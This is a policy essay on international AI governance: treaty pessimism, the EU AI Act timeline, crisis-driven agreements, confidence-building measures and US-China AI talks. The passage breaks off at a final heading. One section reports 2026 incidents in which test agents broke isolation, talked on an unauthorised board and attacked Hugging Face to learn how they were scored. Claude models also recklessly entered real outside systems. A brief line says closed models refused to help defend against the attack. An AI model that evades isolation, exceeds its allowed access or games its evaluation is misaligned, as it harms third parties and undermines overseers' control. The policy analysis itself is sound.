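In *The Early Death of International AI Governance* (2025), the AI policy researcher Anton Leicht says he believes no treaty design could satisfy everyone, because none of the leading AI powers has a real reason to offer terms the others could accept. He thinks many of the people who draft treaties misunderstand this and treat the problem as a coordination puzzle that a clever enough design would solve. He considers meaningful agreements nearly impossible before very powerful AI arrives. He expects reactive governance instead, meaning international rules made in response to a crisis or a visible harm.

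Leicht starts with the United States, which has most of the frontier developers and controls much of the chip supply. State and federal governments could make most of the changes Americans might want in how companies build or use AI. Washington has no domestic standard it wants to export. It might want manufacturing, military bases or help with export controls from its partners, but it does not want them to do more on AI regulation. Leicht also thinks it has become unwilling to make even small concessions to allies.

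Leicht thinks a Chinese proposal would fail without strong American support, because other countries would fear losing access to American chips and models if they joined. Inspections would also risk exposing both powers' secrets. An inspector, or at least the inspector's institution, might need to see confidential model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Even reporting a model's size might reveal something of strategic value. Leicht accepts that verification has made technical progress, but he doubts that such suspicious rivals would trust the results.

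He gives middle powers, such as Britain, Germany and India, little chance of leading. They know less about AI than the governments they would be trying to restrain, and those governments may see their proposals as an attempt to catch up. Britain's series of safety summits lost its focus as more countries joined, and France then dropped the emphasis on safety.

The American part of this argument weakens as other countries' AI improves, because Washington cannot regulate companies in China. Bremmer, in a video summarised by GZERO Media, points out that many startups already use Chinese models because they are cheaper and increasingly competitive. As those models improve, the United States has more to gain from a commitment by China. Leicht may also underestimate the middle powers. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) argues that countries gain influence by hosting negotiations as well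 as by building technology, and gives the Southeast Asian group ASEAN as an example. Britain's experience shows a limit to this, since the host of one summit cannot control the agenda of the next. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but argues that together they can keep some freedom of choice.

The next obstacle Leicht describes is that governments disagree about how important AI is. His evidence is an American plan for chip exports that divided the world into three tiers and gave only the first unlimited access to the best chips. The plan put India in the second tier and split European Union members between tiers. Leicht argues that a government that understood what was at stake would have fought hard over its place, and he saw little sign of this. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the European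 Commission objected publicly when Washington announced the plan in January 2025, and governments that did little may have guessed correctly that it would not last. The Trump administration withdrew the plan that May, before its main requirements took effect.

The general point that governments are not ready for a treaty has better support. Foreign Policy's *Governments Can't Agree on What AI Actually Is* (2026) reports that most countries have called for some kind of international engagement on AI, but there has been little substantial joint action. When governments discuss "AI", one may mean export deals and another may mean safety limits.

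### What happened to the AI Act

Even if governments agreed today, Leicht expects their priorities to change before they could finish a treaty. He cites the EU's AI Act, which officials first treated as a technical law about product safety. Once AI became prominent, governments saw it as a question of economic policy and, to some extent, security. It also began to matter to voters, so ministers and heads of government took over from technical advisers. These leaders had little reason to trust compromises the advisers had made with other priorities in mind, and the law nearly failed.

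| Date | Stage of the AI Act |
| --- | --- |
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its negotiating position |
| November 2023 | France and Germany press for weaker duties on large general-purpose models |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
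| February 2025 | The first bans on particular uses begin to apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| July 2026 | An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postpones the duties for high-risk systems |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| December 2026 | A ban on "nudification" apps, added by the Omnibus, begins to apply |
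| December 2027 | New date for the first high-risk duties, originally due in August 2026 |
| August 2028 | New date for the remaining high-risk duties, originally due in August 2027 |

The postponements came after Leicht wrote, and they strengthen his argument. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) sets out the new dates, which delay the first group of high-risk duties by sixteen months and the second by a year. The last of these duties will take effect more than seven years after the Commission's proposal.

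The Act's passage also counts against Leicht in one respect. Lawmakers reacted to ChatGPT by adding duties for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had hardly considered. The change nearly wrecked the negotiations, but it made the law more relevant to frontier AI. Treaty negotiators would probably find this harder, because EU countries can outvote a reluctant member and the Union has its own courts, whereas any state can decline to join a treaty.

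European politicians now seem to agree more about global rules than about their own. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) describes a debate on 22 October in which members broadly supported cooperation on AI, including with the United States and China. Several compared AI's potential risks to those of nuclear weapons. They disagreed about how far to regulate companies at home, and the Commission defended its decision to withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. Writers who favour national law first recommend the opposite order. Starting with global rules may be easier for politicians, though, because they can call for such rules before anyone has to comply with them.

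### Proposals kept in a drawer

Leicht expects agreements to come in a hurry, so he wants researchers to prepare for them. He imagines several possible triggers. Criminals might use AI to develop a pathogen or launch a devastating cyberattack. Dangerous systems might spread to states or groups that every major power fears, as happened with Iran's nuclear programme before the 2015 deal. The leaders in an AI race might find it too expensive, as naval powers did before the Washington treaty of 1922. Economic disruption might drive large numbers of people across borders.

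None of these would produce a general treaty on AI. Leicht expects exhausted leaders to reach many small agreements, each on a narrow problem, in late-night meetings. Proposals should therefore use the language of the field they concern, such as labour or security policy. Leaders should also be able to adopt one part of a proposal without the rest, and each part should still be useful if few countries join or enforcement is weak. For example, if officials drafted a duty to report serious cyber incidents separately from a limit on training, leaders could reject the limit and still accept the duty.

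He also wants more work on AI in countries that often help to settle disputes, including Switzerland, Qatar and India. If their diplomats know little about the technology when a crisis begins, negotiators will have to guess how these countries will react.

Leicht acknowledges that waiting for a crisis has disadvantages. Some problems will never be covered by an international agreement, because no crisis will draw attention to them. Leaders under pressure can also make terrible bargains, and he cites the Treaty of Versailles, whose negotiators sidelined expert advice in favour of punishing Germany. A reactive agreement also helps only if the first crisis leaves governments able to respond.

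### Chatham House on how a crisis could help

The London policy institute Chatham House made a similar argument at greater length in March 2026, in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes four barriers to a binding agreement. The first is the contest between the United States and China, and its account of this closely matches Leicht's. It also argues that the European Union has become less eager to regulate, and that the EU's AI rules have not spread abroad as some of its earlier digital laws did. That is a problem for anyone who hopes national laws will become global standards without a treaty.

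International institutions are the next barrier because they cannot enforce rules against powerful states. The UN also needs consensus, which pushes its texts towards what the least willing member will accept. The United States has also left several international organisations and agreements.

The paper also describes an imbalance in resources between governments and companies. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which the researchers estimate is less than the major AI companies spend in a week. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act, while an industry estimate put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion for 2026 alone. Regulators therefore rely on companies to describe their own models.

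The last barrier is the decline of shared facts. The researchers argue that people trust scientific institutions less, that countries receive different information, and that companies have reasons to hide what their models can do. Governments that disagree about the evidence will also disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement.

Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis could briefly overcome these barriers. They identify four factors that help the response last: people see the event as a shared threat, someone with accepted authority can act quickly, channels for turning decisions into action already exist, and the main governments and companies have enough reason to keep the reforms once the panic is over. They test these factors on three past crises.

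The financial crisis of 2007–08 erased more than $2 trillion in asset values, and banks failed in all the major economies at once. Central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers, and experts understood how losses spread from one bank to another. The G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation, and governments created the Financial Stability Board to watch for new dangers. The new Basel III standards required banks to hold more capital. Regulators also began to score the largest banks, and any bank that scores above a set level automatically gets closer supervision. Poorer countries suffered from the crisis but had little say in these rules.

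The WannaCry attack of May 2017 was smaller. Malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment to release them. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and the world perhaps $8 billion. An independent researcher stopped its spread by buying a web domain, and Microsoft had already published a fix that many organisations had failed to install. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards. The attack also helped clarify internationally that hospitals should be off limits, but according to the paper, it produced little governance because no institution had the authority or a prepared plan.

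COVID-19 was a much larger crisis than WannaCry. The official death toll is more than seven million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 million to 36 million. Yet governments argued about the origin of the virus, competed for vaccines and blamed one another. The World Health Organization could not enforce its advice. The World Health Assembly eventually adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, but Wilkinson and colleagues consider it weak on access to vaccines and on funding.

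They conclude that the most promising crisis would be one that harmed all the major powers equally, in a field such as finance where experts already have authority and institutions already exist. The size of the disaster matters less than these conditions.

The cases support a narrower conclusion than the one the paper draws about binding international change. Basel III is a set of standards that each country puts into its own law, not a treaty, and the committee that wrote it has no power to bind states. The best of the three examples therefore shows a crisis leading to coordinated national regulation. A better example of a crisis leading to a treaty is the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of April 1986, which the paper mentions only briefly. Governments adopted two conventions that September, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and the other on assistance. The three case studies also cannot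 show that a crisis is necessary, because all of them are crises.

### What governments would have to prepare

The paper's main recommendation is to draft agreements before they are needed. Its model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which reduces the use of certain powerful greenhouse gases under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. American officials had a full draft years before other governments were ready to accept one. (No sudden disaster forced the agreement in the end, so the example shows the value of preparation better than the value of crises.)

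Wilkinson and colleagues want a draft AI treaty with a fixed core and separate modules that governments could choose to suit the emergency. It should use existing means of enforcement where possible. States would also agree in advance on red lines, such as using AI to design biological weapons, and crossing one would trigger an agreed response.

Governments would give their AI safety institutes formal duties in a crisis and form teams of experts from allied countries. They would also prepare emergency powers, with courts and legislatures guarding against abuse. Companies would build ways to shut down or restrict their models and share more information with officials. The paper recommends private channels between rival governments, practice exercises, and help for poorer countries so that richer ones do not impose the new rules on them.

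To have a draft ready, states would need to agree on the main obligations, the wording, the means of implementation and, in general terms, how to manage compliance, but these are many of the questions that the researchers say governments cannot settle now. They answer that a draft commits nobody, so governments can show goodwill in calm conditions and leave the hardest matters, including enforcement and limits on sovereignty, until they decide whether to bring the agreement into force. That may be enough for a reporting duty or an emergency hotline, but a limit on frontier training would still depend on those postponed matters.

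Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best". They would prefer governments to agree before anyone is harmed, but do not expect it.

### The objection that no date would be right

Some opponents of a treaty object to it regardless of timing. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025), Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argue that the United States leads in AI and should keep its lead. They welcome dialogue on safety but think it would be "foolish" for the country to accept formally binding constraints.

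Some who hold this view doubt that countries could agree on what a treaty should protect. People within a single country disagree about what makes a model safe or fair, and a global limit on what AI may say could conflict with the US Constitution's protection of speech. They also reject the comparison with nuclear agreements, which had a clear goal and covered materials that were rare, expensive or hard to move. Inspecting AI would require deep access to models, data and code, which companies and governments are unlikely to grant.

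Their central claim is that authoritarian states would not keep their promises, and that a treaty would hold back the United States while others used it "to either catch up or potentially even race ahead". Reliable verification would answer the worry about racing ahead, because a rival could do that only by cheating. But no improvement in inspection would stop a rival from catching up, because a limit stops the leader first and lets everyone else reach the same level without breaking any rule.

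Unlike the writers who say "not yet", McBride and Thierer name no event that would change their minds. Leicht would support a narrow agreement once the incentives changed, and supporters of national law would negotiate once they had a system to offer. But McBride and Thierer's argument still depends on assumptions that events could change. It would give the United States little reason to refuse a limit if the country lost its lead, or if Americans came to fear their own models more than Chinese ones.

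The Trump administration has taken a similar position. The United States declined to sign the joint statement at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. That September Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. He preferred to leave responsibility with sovereign nations, and he repeated the rejection at India's AI summit in February 2026. By July, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the two leading powers as moving further apart.

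This rejection is broad, but it mainly concerns control by international bodies and does not rule out a bargain between two governments. Leicht had predicted that Washington would prefer bilateral deals on AI, and it did begin talks with Beijing after that summer's incidents.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

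Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company judged that the models had ignored evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

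Governments had responded by early December, but not with a binding international agreement. In September leaders called for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission behind the call, while Komaitis put the coalition at more than 30 in October. The United States and China were absent, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026). The White House obtained voluntary commitments from American companies, under which six agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). California sued OpenAI in November, and in early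 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Critics of the crisis thesis could say that it has failed its first test. The warning was public, four leading developers were involved, and governments still chose statements and domestic measures. Defenders could reply that the crisis was too small, but that reply could excuse any such failure. It carries some weight here only because Wilkinson and colleagues published their conditions in March, before the break-ins.

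The incidents met those conditions poorly. They caused no known deaths and no general economic damage, and each had an innocent-sounding explanation, such as a faulty test. The harm was not shared equally either. All four developers were American, so Beijing could treat the incidents as a failure of American companies. Computer security experts did have the standing to investigate, as METR's work shows. The safety institutes had a network for sharing methods, but no international body was responsible for responding to an AI system that escaped from a test.

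WannaCry, the closest of the three cases, led to national reform, a clearer idea of unacceptable behaviour and very little international law. The response in 2026 looks much the same so far. This fits the paper's account but doesn't show whether a larger crisis would bring a treaty.

It is also too soon to treat the lack of an agreement as a failure. The Chernobyl conventions, which dealt mainly with warning and assistance, took five months. Basel III took more than two years from the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008, and the Pandemic Agreement took more than five years from the start of the emergency. A modest agreement on reporting AI incidents would already be slow by the standard of Chernobyl, but a treaty limiting frontier models would not be late by any of these standards. If a crisis harmed both the United States and China, and two or three years then passed without a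 binding agreement, that would count heavily against the thesis.

A worse possibility for those waiting for a crisis is that small crises could make a strong response to the next one less likely. Leicht suspected that policymakers were getting used to AI progress, so each new event was less likely to alarm them. The same may happen with accidents. If agents break into a few companies every summer and do little lasting damage, officials may start to see the break-ins as a normal part of testing.

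### Why wait for the crisis?

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, had both worked on the UN's advisory body. On 6 July, just before these incidents, they argued in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) that if governments leave serious institution-building until a crisis, "we will already have failed". They think it is almost always cheaper to prevent a technological disaster than to repair the damage.

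They propose an international AI agency that would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments regulate, and provide a place to share information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. Willing countries could start it with scientists, civil society and responsible companies, without a universal treaty. They name Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan and Singapore among the possible founders. They accept that the United States and China will be indispensable in the long run, but do not want either country to delay the start.

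Chesterman and Hall agree that national law matters but consider it insufficient, because most countries cannot regulate frontier AI alone and would end up importing rules others had designed. They also deny that rivalry with China is the main difficulty. They argue that every government faces the same problem because private companies develop the technology with little public oversight. This argument is only partly persuasive, since the United States and China may both want more control over their companies and still refuse to restrain them while the other country's companies continue developing the technology.

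They also criticised Sam Altman's proposal, published four days earlier, for an American-led forum of governments and technical experts. They wrote that it was better than having every country improvise, but that it did not mention the UN. Such a forum would probably appeal more to Washington but leave most countries out.

The disagreement with Chatham House is smaller than it appears, and is mainly about how much states will do before a crisis frightens them. Wilkinson and colleagues found that crises strengthen existing institutions and rarely create good new ones. A coalition could open Chesterman and Hall's agency now, so that it already existed when an accident happened, and then give it stronger powers if governments were willing.

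The agency would not satisfy McBride and Thierer, because it could not bind the United States. It would also be of little use without information from American companies, which disclosed much of what the public knows about the summer's break-ins. Existing law could help it get that information, which supports the writers who put national law first. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. If the EU joined the coalition, the coalition's members could use that law to back their requests for evidence from American companies, even while the United States stayed out.

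## The view that confidence-building should come first

Supporters of confidence-building want the United States and China to open hotlines, report accidents to each other and practise for emergencies now, and to leave limits on AI models until later. They reason that two governments can distrust each other too much to sign a treaty and still want to avoid a conflict that neither intends. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. During the Cold War, similar modest steps eventually led to a treaty with strict limits, but that took fifteen years and a new leader in Moscow.

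### How the measures work between rivals

A government has to guess a rival's intentions from its actions. A large military exercise near a border can look like the start of an invasion, and a cautious general will prepare for one. If the rival announces the exercise six weeks ahead and invites foreign officers to watch, the general can check whether the troops do what the notice said. Neither side has to give up any weapons for this, and real preparations for war become easier to spot because unannounced troop movements stand out.

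Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to large AI models in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. Their report came out of a workshop that OpenAI and a security laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, held for people from AI companies, universities, government and civil society. They argue that such measures take little effort to arrange because few parties need to bargain over them. A government also risks less of its reputation on a voluntary step than on a treaty, and can change or drop the step as the technology develops. Small measures can later grow into formal rules, which is useful when rivals start with little trust.

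The measures are also not very intrusive. Shoker and her colleagues observe that states dislike agreements that expose their military abilities, and are even less willing to limit those abilities without a guarantee that their rivals will do the same. A hotline neither exposes nor limits them. However, the workshop's participants saw confidence-building as a companion to talks at the United Nations, and did not ask governments to postpone other negotiations. The case for doing it *before* a treaty also depends on the claim that rivals must trust each other before they can accept limits.

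These measures deal with accidents and misunderstandings, but a race to build stronger AI can happen without either. If the United States and China each know that the other is developing more capable models as fast as it can, better information will not slow them down.

A channel could still matter a great deal in an emergency. If the AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July 2026 had broken into a Chinese power company instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have had only hours to decide whether the American government had ordered an attack. Washington could call to explain the mistake, but it would say the same thing if it had ordered the attack. It would need to offer evidence, such as records of what the agents did or a shutdown that Chinese engineers could observe. This would be much easier if the two sides had agreed beforehand what evidence to provide.

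### The measures proposed for AI models

A hotline works only if someone at the other end answers, understands the message and reaches a decision-maker quickly. In February 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary. Shoker and colleagues report several explanations from researchers. Some thought the Chinese military saw such contacts as a disadvantage that made brazen behaviour seem normal. Another suggested that Chinese officers avoid carrying bad news to their superiors for fear of blame. Training and clear procedures might ease that fear, but they would not help with a government that thinks it benefits from its rival's anxiety. A third major power could also try to exploit a crisis conversation between the other two.

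Incident sharing would extend a practice from aviation and computer security, where organisations report accidents and near misses so that others can avoid them. Sharing requires a trusted body with enough staff to collect reports and check their quality. The workshop could not settle what counts as an incident. A model that unexpectedly helps design a biological agent is very different from a campaign that uses an ordinary model to send spam, though both might belong in a database. Companies would also worry about trade secrets and users' privacy. Other industries address these concerns with anonymous reports, confidentiality agreements and security audits, but it is less clear why a government would report an embarrassing failure to a rival.

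A channel between governments may also fail to reach the people who need the information. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that closed American models had refused to help his staff fight the July break-in (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). His staff used an open Chinese model instead.

Model documentation is easier to arrange because the developer does not have to hand over the model. A system card describes what a model is for, where it fails and what testers found when they tried to make it misbehave. For military uses, Shoker and colleagues would also include the risk that operators rely on the system too much, since this information could help outsiders interpret an accident. But outsiders often cannot check the claims, and a rival may have reasons to exaggerate or understate a model's abilities.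 The leading AI companies now routinely publish system cards, but for commercial models and not the versions that armed forces use.

Content provenance methods would help governments recognise forged messages in a crisis. In March 2022 a fake video showed the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his soldiers to surrender. One method attaches a cryptographic record of where a file came from and how people have edited it. Another hides a watermark in the content itself. Forgers can remove some text watermarks by paraphrasing and some image watermarks by compressing the file, and they can add false marks to genuine material. Some governments may not want these methods to work, because they value operations that nobody can trace to them. A state could still promise unilaterally to mark its diplomatic and security communications.

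Governments would reveal even less by publishing only their procedures. A defence ministry could name the officials who must approve a risky AI system, or state which abilities require extra approval, without describing any particular system. Rivals would learn who is responsible, but not whether those officials follow the rules.

Joint exercises require more trust. In collaborative red teaming, experts from several organisations or countries work together to find a model's dangerous abilities. In a table-top exercise, officials talk through an imagined crisis and learn how the others would respond. NATO's cyber defence centre drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries to its Locked Shields exercise in 2022, though these were mostly friendly countries. The workshop's participants accepted that even a simulation can be hard to organise between rivals. Academics and former officials may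 have to start with unofficial meetings.

The workshop's remaining proposal was to share tests and the data used to train models to refuse dangerous requests. This would help small developers that cannot afford their own biologists or chemists. However, export laws restrict some of this information, and a set of known dangerous questions does not protect against undiscovered dangers. Shoker and colleagues thought it safer to try sharing early, while the data still consisted of public information.

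AI companies can carry out many of these confidence-building measures themselves, even when governments will not act. But the measures most useful in a military crisis need governments to take part, and in 2023 the participants could not say what would persuade different states to join.

### Incidents at Sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed and crowded each other, and sometimes collided. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It required ships watching the other side to keep a safe distance and commanders to announce their manoeuvres with agreed signals. It also banned crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Naval officers met every year to review complaints, mostly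 out of public view.

In 1985 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were far less common than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when many other contacts stopped. But the agreement did not end deliberate confrontation. In February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships that had entered Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

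The agreement did not limit the size of either navy, and both countries went on building warships. But it was legally binding, unlike most of what the 2023 workshop proposed. Governments can therefore sign a short treaty about behaviour long before they are ready to limit capability. An AI version might oblige each side to report an escaped agent within a set number of hours, though an escaped agent would be harder to define than a collision at sea.

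The United States and China have had less success with similar arrangements. A 1998 agreement set up regular talks on safety at sea but contained no rules of conduct. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for eleven days. The two countries added voluntary rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, but the Chinese military still refused Austin's call in 2023.

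### From Helsinki to limits on tanks

The best precedent for moving from confidence-building to binding limits comes from Europe. On 1 August 1975 the leaders of 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Helsinki Final Act, which contained a few modest promises to announce military exercises. The same states strengthened those promises in Stockholm in 1986, and in 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe.

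| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Conventional forces treaty, 1990 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | Political commitment | Political commitment | Binding treaty |
| Information | 21 days' notice of exercises above 25,000 troops | 42 days' notice from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Detailed yearly data on forces and equipment |
| Outside checks | Observers if the host chose to invite them | Compulsory invitations for exercises from 17,000 troops; inspections that the host could not refuse | Regular and short-notice inspections |
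| Limits on weapons | None | None | For each alliance, 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters |

The Helsinki rules were weak. In September 1981, while pressing Poland's government to suppress the Solidarity trade union, the Soviet Union held a huge military exercise, Zapad-81, and left required details out of its notice. The Stockholm rules worked better. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, less than a year after the agreement. By the end of 1995, the parties to the 1990 treaty had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment.

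Supporters of confidence-building can also point to the Cold War talks in which NATO and the Warsaw Pact tried to start with limits. The two alliances negotiated in Vienna from 1973 to 1989 over cutting troops in central Europe but never reached an agreement, partly because they could not agree how many troops the Warsaw Pact had. The 1986 Stockholm agreement on confidence-building measures gave officials experience of inspections and advance notice of military exercises, which the negotiators of the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe could use.

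Confidence-building probably did not cause the most important change, which was the Soviet Union's willingness to cut its forces. Ten years of exchanging notices had made little difference to those forces before Mikhail Gorbachev became leader in March 1985, wanting to spend less on the military. His government agreed to inspections at the Stockholm talks, and in December 1988 he announced a unilateral cut of half a million troops. Negotiations on the conventional forces treaty opened the following March and took only twenty months. The European record suggests that confidence-building helps governments reach a good agreement quickly once they want one, but it is much weaker evidence that confidence-building creates that desire.

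The slow pace of confidence-building is also a problem. At the end of 2026 ChatGPT is only four years old, while it took 15 years to get from the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 1990.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Biden administration officials held one formal meeting on AI with their Chinese counterparts, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, but they did not sign a treaty or agree on any way to check compliance. The promise was easy for Washington, which had adopted the same policy on its own in 2022, but it gave the two countries a shared public statement about military AI.

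Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, they talked about guardrails but signed nothing. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that they meant different things by "stability", which she called a "mutually useful ambiguity". According to a more hopeful commentary from Fudan University (2026), the meeting had helped to make the discussion of AI more practical.

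By late July the American and Chinese governments were planning a dialogue. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators suspected that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI. On the American side, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, told readers a few days before Xi's September visit to Washington to expect little agreement.

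The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York that week. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI between the two countries, although they had already held one in Geneva. Roytburg notes that Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that people must always control the development of AI.

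The written results were more substantial than Trump's post suggested. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) both record the new dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House added that the two sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other, questions that the 2023 workshop also left open.

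Xinhua's list includes a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The memorandum could be at least as useful as the AI channel, since officers facing an unexplained drone or missile may not know for some time whether AI was responsible.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. The account records no agreement to do so and mentions neither the incident channel nor the AI dialogue session planned for that month. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China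 Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presented this as a firmer commitment than either government has published. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) puts more emphasis on the contrast between the two leaders, reporting that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hold back innovation.

The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

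| Date | Subject | In both governments' written accounts | Reported by one side only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Nuclear weapons | Humans should control the decision to use them | |
| September 2026 | Dialogue on AI | Talks on risks and benefits, with the next session in November | The United States: both sides will call AI "super intelligence" |
| September 2026 | AI incidents | A communication channel between the two countries | |
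| November 2026 | Guardrails | Nothing specific | Trump: the leaders agreed that some were needed |
| November 2026 | Military decisions | Nothing | Bessent: the leaders agreed that humans should always take part |

Bessent's words leave the scope of the military understanding unclear. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then spoke only of major military actions. The broader version might require a person to approve a ship's automatic defence against an incoming missile, while the narrower one might cover little beyond the start of a large operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

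Human involvement also doesn't guarantee good judgment. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. As Shoker and colleagues recount, the ship's Aegis defence system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft. The commander of a nearby ship correctly judged that it was civilian, but he trusted the system more than himself and kept quiet. People were involved at every stage, so the attack would have satisfied either version of Bessent's rule.

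Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent denied that this competition would affect the military understanding. His view has some Cold War precedent, since the Incidents at Sea agreement survived a naval arms race, but that agreement also shows how narrow such cooperation can remain. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

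### Britain's Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a wider agreement on 30 November 2026. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants the group's members to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The prime minister's office set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

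The G20 is a sensible place to try this because it includes the United States, China, India and the European Union. But it works by consensus, so any member can weaken the text. Independent checks may be the hardest part. The United States objects to international control, and some poorer countries suspect that safety rules will keep them from getting advanced technology. Roytburg quotes Pakistan, which is not a G20 member, warning at the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

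Burnham's plan reverses the order favoured by writers who want national law first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham indicated the international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. A British law could bind developers without anyone else's consent. If Parliament waits for twenty governments and organisations to agree on a voluntary text, confidence-building will delay a binding rule.

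### Whether soft steps have led to binding ones

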